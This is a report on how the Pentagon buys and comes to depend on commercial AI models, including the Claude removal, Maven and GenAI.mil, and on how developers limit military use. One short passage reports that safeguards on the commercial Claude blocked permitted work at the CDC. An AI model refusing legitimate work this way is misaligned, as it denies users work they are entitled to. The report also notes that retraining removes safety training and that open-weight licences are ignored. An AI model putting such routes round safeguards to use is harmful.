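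Nobody knows how often prototypes lead to production across the Pentagon as a whole. The department tracks other transactions for production, which came to about $2 billion in 2024, but it has no systematic record of prototypes that led to ordinary production contracts. Officials compiled a list of 48 such contracts by hand for a report to Congress, but GAO found that only seven were ordinary production contracts and most of the rest were other transactions. The Pentagon said it had left a field out of its data request, and it agreed to set up a proper tracking system.

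It is also hard to tell how much of the money reaches newcomers. About half of the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of companies and universities whose managers distribute projects among the members. Some federal records list the manager as the supplier instead of the member doing the work. Nontraditional contractors took part "to a significant extent" in agreements that received 94 percent of the spending from 2021 to 2024, but supplying one important component to a large defence company can count as significant. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon were among the ten largest recipients.

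A production agreement doesn't guarantee that a product works well. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, for an augmented-reality headset based on a commercial product. After technical problems and delays, the Army reduced the programme, and by April 2025 it had committed only about $1.4 billion. Defence officials told GAO that a well-written agreement can't make up for a badly planned purchase.

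### The push for speed since 2025

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to make other transactions and commercial solutions openings its default for software. In April President Trump's executive order on defence acquisition directed the Pentagon to prefer other transactions more generally. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), a market analysis for government contractors, describes spending on these agreements as steady, but it covers only information technology, and fiscal 2025 ended only six months after Hegseth's order.

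The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, changed who manages purchases. It replaced program executive officers, who were in charge of individual groups of programmes, with "portfolio acquisition executives", who are meant to manage related programmes together. Congress also added checks on AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) lists among them a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, due within 180 days, and a team to develop standards for testing AI models and using them ethically.

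*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. Under them, the Pentagon must aim to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and must treat a supplier's ability to meet this schedule as a primary criterion in future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Defense Innovation Unit becomes the department's main centre for adopting commercial products.

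Hegseth's innovation memorandum also addresses the valley of death by requiring each portfolio executive to set aside money for inserting new technology quickly, so that a successful prototype doesn't have to wait for its own line in the budget. The requirement starts with the fiscal 2028 budget, which can't pay for anything before October 2027.

The 30-day target faces a similar problem. Officials have to approve the security of new software before it can run on a military network, and Courtney, a Navy officer, reports that approval routinely takes three to six months in all three services he examined. He doubts that the Barrier Removal Board will solve this, because it deals with individual delays after they arise. He would prefer a standing certification process that lets one service accept a model another has already tested. Hegseth accepted that speed has drawbacks, writing that "the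 risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### What AI companies told Bowne

These reforms are based on the assumption that procurement rules are what keep technology companies away. The companies might instead object to military work itself, as many Google employees did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. If so, a better contract would do little to attract them.

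To find out, Bowne identified 370 US-based firms whose AI products looked useful to the military and invited them to take a 73-question survey. Executives or other business decision-makers from 111 of the firms completed it. He then interviewed 15 of these people, from companies that varied in size and defence experience. About 84 percent of the companies surveyed were small businesses by the government's definition, and 23 percent had never performed a defence contract.

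| Statement in the survey | Agreed or strongly agreed | Including "somewhat agree" |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon is an attractive customer | 79% | 91% |
| Our company trusts the Pentagon to use AI ethically | 65% | 76% |
| My company is comfortable with the Pentagon using our product for lethal purposes | 54% | 65% |
| Competing for a Pentagon contract is harder and slower than competing for a commercial one | 75% | 88% |

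Only 11 percent expressed any discomfort with lethal use, and a quarter were neutral. None of the 15 interviewees called ethics an absolute obstacle to working with the Pentagon. However, several from start-ups said their companies would not be comfortable providing technology for lethal use, even with a human in control. Several others worried mainly about their reputation with commercial customers. Bowne concluded that contract law and procurement practice discouraged companies more than ethical concerns did.

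One interviewee from a large company said it would happily make the equivalent of cars for the military but would hesitate to make tanks. For example, it would sell a general computer vision service and leave the Pentagon to train the model and put it on a drone. Such a company limits what it builds but not how the customer uses it, whereas Anthropic's restrictions apply to the customer's use of a general product.

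Bowne's results probably overstate the industry's enthusiasm. The participants were volunteers, and a company that wanted to avoid the military had little reason to take the survey. He couldn't draw a random sample, because no complete list of such companies exists, and he warns against applying the percentages to the whole industry. He also worked for the Pentagon and told the participants so, which may have led some of them to give more favorable answers out of politeness.

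The study also predates the present dispute. Bowne submitted his thesis in February 2023, although it appeared online only in 2025. Most of the companies in his sample were small, and many had specialised products. The statement about lethal use doesn't mention autonomous weapons, so a company that would help officers plan strikes but refused to let a machine choose targets by itself could have agreed with it. The survey is good evidence that many AI companies wanted defence work, but it doesn't show how many would have accepted that work without conditions.

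### Who writes the use terms

An ordinary purchase of commercial software starts from the seller's usual licence, while an other transaction starts from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". A developer could ask for a ban on using its model in autonomous weapons that its public licence lacks, or the Pentagon could ask for broader permission than that licence gives, such as use for every lawful purpose. Either term can bind both sides if they agree to it and no other law forbids it.

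With this freedom, the company can no longer rely on the rule that favours its usual licence, and the government loses standard clauses such as its one-sided right to terminate. The termination clause is especially important to a developer that cares how the military uses its product, because if the agreement lets either side withdraw, the developer can leave when it objects to a new use. Under an ordinary contract, it would generally have to keep performing or face a claim for breach.

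In practice, the outcome depends a good deal on who understands the rules. Several of Bowne's interviewees said officials had insisted on standard defence clauses in agreements that didn't require them. Some experienced contractors didn't know they could negotiate intellectual property terms. The government is also short of expertise. One part of the Pentagon told GAO it had turned down requests for production other transactions because it lacked experienced officials to handle them.

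Moving a prototype into production requires a new agreement, so the parties may have to bargain again. A start-up that has spent its prototype money may then give up a restriction to win the larger award. A developer with plenty of commercial income can hold out for longer, particularly if the military has tested its product and would need a new competition to buy a rival's. Anthropic was still at the prototype stage under its July 2025 agreement when Hegseth, in a January 2026 memorandum on AI, told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. This left the Pentagon's negotiators with much less discretion than the statute allows.

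## How a military comes to rely on a commercial model

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for developing agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. Eight months later, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only one of the four companies had reached those systems because a model has to pass through several more stages after the contract is signed before anyone in the military can use it.

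### From the developer to the user

The developer trains the model, and may train a separate version for national security customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A cloud company, Amazon in Claude's case, then loads the weights onto servers in an accredited data centre, which officials have checked and authorised to hold information up to a certain level of secrecy.

Officials also have to approve the model for each network. The Pentagon has separate networks for controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret), Secret material and Top Secret material, and it further limits access to its most sensitive projects. Approval can be slow even at the lowest level. ChatGPT was due on the Pentagon's unclassified AI service in early July 2026 (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in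 *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. Delays like this make Hegseth's 30-day target for new models hard to meet.

Testing is also limited because it shows only how a model responds to the prompts testers thought of, and they can't read its weights to find out how it will respond to others. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers said at a July 2026 hearing that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them like physical hardware. They were arguing against Anthropic, but the models that replaced Claude present the same difficulty.

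An integrator then builds the model into a larger system. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. An analyst might ask such a system what has changed at an airfield since yesterday. The software finds the relevant reports, combines them with instructions Palantir's engineers wrote, sends both to the language model and displays the answer. The analyst may not know which company's model produced it.

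The table shows who has control at each stage when the military's side runs a closed copy of the model, as it did with Claude.

| Stage | Who can see the military's use? | Who can change the model? | Who can stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody, because it hasn't started | The developer | The developer, by declining to supply the model |
| Hosting | The cloud company, if its contract allows; not the developer | The developer, but only by supplying a new version | The cloud company or the Pentagon |
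| Approval | Officials see test results | Nobody; a new version needs new tests | Security officials, by withholding approval |
| Integration | The integrator, as far as its contract and clearances allow | The integrator, by switching to another approved model | The integrator or the Pentagon |
| Daily use | The unit and its commanders | Nobody in the unit | The Pentagon, by closing accounts |

The developer's control is nearly all at the beginning, unless it runs its own filters in the classified service, as OpenAI says it does.

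A military that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can control every stage after training and keep using the same version for as long as the computers last. It still has to approve the model, build it into other systems and find staff to maintain it, and it depends on somebody publishing a better version when the old one becomes outdated.

A military that runs its own models also needs a lot of computing power. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department couldn't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme under which the government would own data centres and contractors would operate them. The military may therefore still depend on companies for the computers and the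 people who look after them.

### GenAI.mil and Maven

Before 2025, Pentagon staff who worked with generative AI mostly used what Mazol called "homebrew" models, developed by the Air Force's research laboratory and other offices. He said there were about 80,000 users when President Trump's second term began. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for office work and similar tasks. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026.

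By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it almost every day, according to Mazol's figures (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, Graham reported a senior official's figure of more than 2 million users in one week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), which is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used it. The officials may have counted users differently.

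Neither number is strong evidence of reliance. Someone who uses GenAI.mil to tidy up emails would lose very little without it. The half a million frequent users are better evidence, though some of them may have been told to use it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said staff couldn't bring work to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, but a team that works this way for a year may find it hard to stop.

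Fewer people use Maven, but for more sensitive work. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. Palantir took over Google's part after Google withdrew. The system now combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. It uses tools, only some of them large language models, to turn this data into targeting recommendations.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, with a regular place in the Pentagon's plans and budget, by the end of September. Palantir's contract ceiling had already risen above $1 billion. The Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had replaced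 "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). If the Pentagon has switched those systems off, it could not easily return to them after a falling-out with Palantir.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The war began at the end of February 2026, a day after Hegseth announced that he was banning Anthropic from military work, but the military kept using Claude. A source familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that its main task was to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns, summarise findings and pick out relevant information faster than a human analyst could.

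It is less clear how much Claude influenced the choice of targets. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said a human was still involved, but that AI was doing work that used to take days. Stanley later said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Neither figure measures Claude's contribution, because Montgomery was talking about AI in general and Maven has other tools, including computer vision.

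A model that only summarises reports can still affect a strike. If thirty reports describe a building as a weapons store and one mentions that families have moved in, an officer who reads only a summary may not learn about the families if it leaves that report out. The published accounts don't show how often officers checked Claude's summaries against the original reports.

They do suggest that the military couldn't quickly do without it. In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that estimate, Claude was probably in use for most or all of the 38 days. One expert quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, called this the clearest signal of how highly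 the Pentagon valued the tool. It could equally mean that no other model was approved for the same networks.

### The parts of reliance

The capability gap is the difference in quality between the model a military has and the best one it could switch to. In March 2026 an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

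The contractor was reporting on an unpopular order and Michael was defending it, and neither was describing a controlled test. They could both be right, because OpenAI and xAI had released new models in the meantime. A capability gap can close in a few months without the military doing anything, and it can reopen just as fast.

People can also mistake other problems for a capability gap. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, such as those against building agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) or giving the AI access to an email inbox, which a better model wouldn't remove. Another Pentagon official had said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, so the complaint may not apply to everyone.

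A replacement also needs its own security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

The integrator then has to make the new model work. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and a source told Reuters that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. For example, a prompt that reliably gets a table of place names and coordinates from one model might get a paragraph from another, and the next program in the chain would fail because it needs a table. Engineers have to find such faults one by one, and in a targeting system they have to find them all before anyone uses it.

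Users also have to adapt. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers stood to lose agents they had built to sort through data. The IT contractor said career technology staff hated the order partly because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

Indirect reliance is the hardest kind to measure, because a military can depend on a model through companies it has no contract with. For example, an aircraft maintenance contractor may rent scheduling software from a second company, which sends some of the software's requests to Claude through a third. The Air Force sees only the maintenance schedule, and the contractor may not know that Claude is involved either. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that even compiling an accurate list of such connections can be complex.

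### The removal of Claude

Officials expected the removal to be difficult. In February 2026, before the final break, one told Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February and allowed six months for the removal, which would have ended in late August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September. Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. She also told contractors to stop using the products on Pentagon work. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September.

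The order was slow to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force didn't issue its own version until 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory sent contractors a notice telling them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Contractors who first heard of the requirement from that notice had less than eight weeks to comply.

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another developer or to remove Claude in a way that made it easy to restore.

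Davies reserved for herself the power to grant exemptions. She would consider one only for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The office requesting it also had to submit a plan to reduce the risks. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes her memo as limiting exemptions to "rare and extraordinary circumstances". There is no public account of how many she granted, if any. A list of any exemptions would show where the military thought it had no substitute.

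On 10 September Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago", with ChatGPT and Grok among the replacements. If he is right, most of the migration took roughly six months, much less than Saunders estimated for certification alone. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals, or the new models may have gone into systems that already had most of the approvals they needed.

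Michael's figure needs some caution because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work, or what the change had cost. The last 10 percent may well include the hardest cases. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on 25 September, four days before the deadline, so that ruling gave the military no reason to stop the change.

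A month later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so those reports don't contradict Michael's account of the summer. The evidence suggests that the military could replace its only supplier for classified work in six months or a little more, during a war, at a cost outsiders can't estimate.

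### One supplier or the whole industry

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with its developer, because any company can fall behind its competitors. If each network has several approved models, the military can switch when a supplier refuses a condition or its model is no longer the best. The Pentagon plans to offer leading commercial models on its Secret and Top Secret networks as well as on GenAI.mil.

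Having several developers' models available should greatly reduce dependence on any one developer. The approvals would already be in place, and engineers could test their prompts on two or three models from the start. However, the Pentagon would have to keep the alternatives in working order. The four agreements of July 2025 did not give it a ready substitute for Claude in March 2026.

Toh and Mullins describe a broader kind of dependence. They argue that the government had begun handing technology development to companies by the end of the 1970s and sped up in the 1980s and 1990s, losing much of its ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to make innovation cheaper and faster, but defence companies merged after the Cold War, competition shrank and costs didn't fall. Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest result of this policy and argue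 that the military now mostly rents technology it has little capacity to control or oversee.

Their history explains the Pentagon's shortage of skilled staff better than it explains its need for Claude. The government never had the ability to build large language models, so it could not have given that ability up. The market for these models also looks different from the one for fighter aircraft, since at least three companies were ready to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks broke down.

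Maven fits their argument much better. Public money paid for its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. When Palantir replaced Claude with other models, the military became less dependent on Anthropic but no less dependent on Palantir. Replacing Palantir would mean moving the data, rebuilding the workflows and retraining more than 100,000 people. The number of users doubled while the Pentagon was removing Claude.

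Suppliers can also share a weakness. Stanley said in September that the whole industry was short of computing capacity, a problem a military can't solve by switching developers. In a National Defense University essay, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that AI makes militaries dependent on sound data, reliable models and resilient information networks. If an enemy planted false reports in a shared database, for example, every model that used it could repeat them.

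Toh and Mullins would have the Pentagon keep buying commercial AI, but they want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts of the infrastructure, especially the data systems that models draw on. They accept that this would be expensive and inefficient at first. If the Pentagon owned those systems, it could change its integrator as well as its models, but it would still have to buy the leading models from the same few companies.

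## Kinds of use restriction and what each can enforce

A military that depends on a commercial model also has to deal with the limits its developer sets. Developers restrict military use in five main ways. These differ in whom they bind, how the developer learns of a breach and what it can do next. A car-hire firm could use versions of all five:

- A company principle is a public promise about the company's own conduct. The firm might announce that it doesn't supply cars for racing. The promise binds no customer, and outsiders usually can't enforce it. Employees and journalists are the people most likely to notice if the firm breaks it.
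- A usage policy or contract term binds a customer who has agreed to it, like a clause against driving off paved roads. A developer that runs the service itself can monitor use, and it can suspend or sue a customer who breaks the terms.
- A licence on downloadable weights binds whoever downloads them. It is as if the firm had published the plans for its car on condition that nobody built a racing version. The firm can't see into anyone's garage and has no account to close, so it has to hear of a breach from someone else and then go to court.
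- A technical limit makes the forbidden use difficult, like a device that caps the car's speed. It works whether or not the customer has agreed to it.
- Withdrawal of service means taking the car back. This is a response more than a rule, but a usage policy has little force without it.

### Google's principles and Project Maven

Google's part of Project Maven was to train software to label the cars, buildings and people in drone footage. According to The Intercept (2019), employees began protesting as soon as the contract became public in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 of them signed a letter that April. In the letter, which Trope reprints in part, they asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

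Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that the military could easily use it to help with both once Google delivered it. They also warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to recruit, which gave management a commercial reason to listen. Kelleher (2018) reported that dozens of employees resigned in May.

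On 1 June executives told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract but planned to keep working on it until its 18-month term ended in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that they had not ruled out other military AI work. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. The contract isn't public, but if it followed the usual defence rules, it contained a clause obliging Google to keep working until any dispute was over. Stopping early would also have damaged Google's past-performance record, which officials consult when choosing between bidders.

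Google published its AI Principles on 7 June, with a list of "AI applications we will not pursue" that included weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was much less than the letter had asked for. Google could still sell the military anything outside these categories, and Pichai wrote that it would continue working with the armed forces in many other areas. According to Trope, Google won contracts over the next three years to detect corrosion on Navy ships, support Air Force maintenance and provide cloud security for the Defense Innovation Unit, as well as part of a large CIA cloud contract. The principles might not have ruled out even Maven, because software that labels objects in a video is not a weapon by itself.

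Google removed the list in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (The Star, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*). Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by saying that AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and that democracies should lead its development. Google could drop the promise without anyone's agreement because it had made it unilaterally. That December the Pentagon put Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil for office work, which the 2018 list might also have allowed.

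Maven continued without Google. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has remained the project's main industry partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir simply took over, because public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft continued to do for Maven. The military got its software regardless of who did the work. The protesters changed what Google's own engineers worked on, and that is about as much as a company principle can achieve.

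### Usage policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI then rewrote the policy without announcing that it had dropped the military ban. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons.

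Both versions of OpenAI's policy prohibit an engineer from using ChatGPT to write guidance software for a missile. The old version also prohibited an army clerk from using it to process supply orders, which the new version allows. It is less clear whether the new version allows an officer to use ChatGPT to plan ammunition deliveries for an attack. OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

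Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, objected that it makes little sense to separate a weapon from the command systems that direct it. Maven supports her point, since it produces targeting recommendations but doesn't fire weapons itself. Heidy Khlaaf, who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the new wording put legality ahead of safety, because much of warfare is legal.

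The old ban may not have restrained anyone much. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. But the episode does show that the developer controls its usage policy, since OpenAI needed no customer's consent to change its terms. A later management could tighten them again just as easily, unless a contract fixed them for a period.

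Anthropic kept strict rules for the general public and negotiated exceptions with governments. Its *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or inside another company's product. It prohibits developing weapons and writing or running software for targeting. It also prohibits tracking people without their consent, and gives "battlefield management" as one example. But another clause lets Anthropic adapt the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract and remaining safeguards adequate.

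Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes the first exceptions, from 2024. They allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the terms for Claude Gov also permitted offensive cyber operations. The dispute with the Pentagon was about the two uses Anthropic still refused, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

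The public policy is a poor guide to what a military may do with Claude, because the terms that apply are in contracts that outsiders mostly can't read. The policy bans targeting software, for example, yet Claude is used inside Maven. Exceptions may also weaken the developer's position over time, because each one gives the customer more reason to think the remaining rules are negotiable.

Anthropic can enforce the policy on its commercial service. Its staff monitor use and may warn customers, slow their access or close their accounts. If the Pentagon had broken the terms while using its classified copy of the model, Anthropic could have done little except claim damages or withhold the next version.

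### Meta's licence for Llama

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". People accept the policy by using the model, and Meta invites anyone who learns of a violation to report it by email.

Llama 2 came with a similar ban, and Chinese military researchers ignored it. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which are part of the Chinese military's main research academy. The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 further to answer military questions, and designed the resulting model, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and support operational decisions. In a separate paper, researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aerospace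 company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

ChatBIT may not have been very useful. Its developers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could achieve much. In their paper, the developers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

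The ChatBIT case is better evidence about enforcement. Reuters learned of it because the model's developers had published a paper. If they had kept the work secret, Meta would probably never have known. Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. It could in theory have sued, but an American court could do little to a Chinese military academy.

In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of Llama. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that US defence and national security agencies could use the model, as could contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The uses he described included an Oracle tool for summarising aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, was adapting Llama for uses closer to combat, such as helping to plan operations and identify adversaries'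 vulnerabilities.

Assaad (2024) argued in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision appeared to violate Meta's own policy. However, the owner of a model can legally permit uses that the model's licence forbids.

The announcement also suggests that the licence had most affected companies like Lockheed Martin, which had good reason to want Meta's permission because it has lawyers, American assets and a reputation to protect. The Chinese researchers could use the model without permission. A licence on open weights is likely to restrain law-abiding users far more than anyone else, and in this case they included some users Meta decided it wanted.

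### Limits in the technology

Developers can also build restrictions into the product. They can use safety training to teach a model to decline certain kinds of request, and add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. They can also control where the model runs.

Technical measures such as safety training and filters act at the moment of use, so they don't depend on someone discovering a breach later. Once the developer has given up control of the weights, safety training remains in them, though retraining can remove it. Filters are part of the surrounding software, so a copy of the weights alone doesn't include them.

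OpenAI relies partly on cloud hosting to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. Under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it supplies models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). OpenAI argues that its models therefore can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require running a model on an edge device.

That argument is fairly strong for a drone that has to choose targets while an enemy is jamming its communications, but weaker for one with a working connection. Both sides in Ukraine have used satellite internet to fly drones. A model in a data centre could also help select a target before launch. Cloud-only hosting therefore limits one way of building an autonomous weapon, but the model could still be used in some of the steps leading up to a strike.

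OpenAI also claims that other developers reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It made this claim while defending its own agreement, but the point about usage policies fits Claude Gov.

A developer may have a good reason to reduce its safeguards, because they can block permitted work. An analyst may have a legitimate need to translate a captured bomb-making manual, but the manual contains the kind of text that filters are meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that a blocked request does not by itself mean the user violated its policy. Safeguards on the commercial version of Claude blocked permitted work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

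Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a military sends a model 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 are forbidden, and the filter blocks 95 percent of the forbidden requests and 1 percent of the permitted ones. It will then block 19 forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the blocked requests are forbidden. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more forbidden requests.

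A developer can get round this by considering who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic, for example, lets cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. This allows more legitimate work through, but it relies on the developer's judgement of the customer. If an approved customer later uses the model for something else, the adjusted filter may not detect it.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

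On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. It had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance, and the company announced a review on 15 August.

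Microsoft had also promised not to look at customers' data, which limited how it could investigate their use of its services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, the company's president, told employees that the reviewers had never opened the Israeli ministry's files and had instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. He said these contained evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and the amount of Azure storage it was using in the Netherlands.

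On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place. According to an Associated Press story carried by The New Arab, the review had determined that Israel was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith's wording was more cautious, and he said the review was still going on.

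Smith thanked The Guardian, which had relied partly on sources outside Microsoft. Those sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. Microsoft could therefore enforce its terms only after journalists had identified what to investigate. The Associated Press had also published an investigation of Israel's use of Azure that February, and employees had been protesting the company's work for the Israeli military.

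The recordings had probably been moved before Microsoft acted. Sources told The Guardian that they had been held in a Dutch data centre and that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved them out of the country within days of the August report. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which reproduces parts of the newspaper's account, adds that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

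Microsoft stopped supplying the service seven weeks after the first report, which is fast for a company investigating a government. But a customer with enough warning and another supplier can move data in less time. There is no public evidence that the cut-off ended the surveillance.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, not an AI product, but it provides the fullest wartime record of a company limiting how a military uses a commercial service. SpaceX donated an initial batch of terminals to Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces came to depend on them to communicate, watch drone footage and aim artillery.

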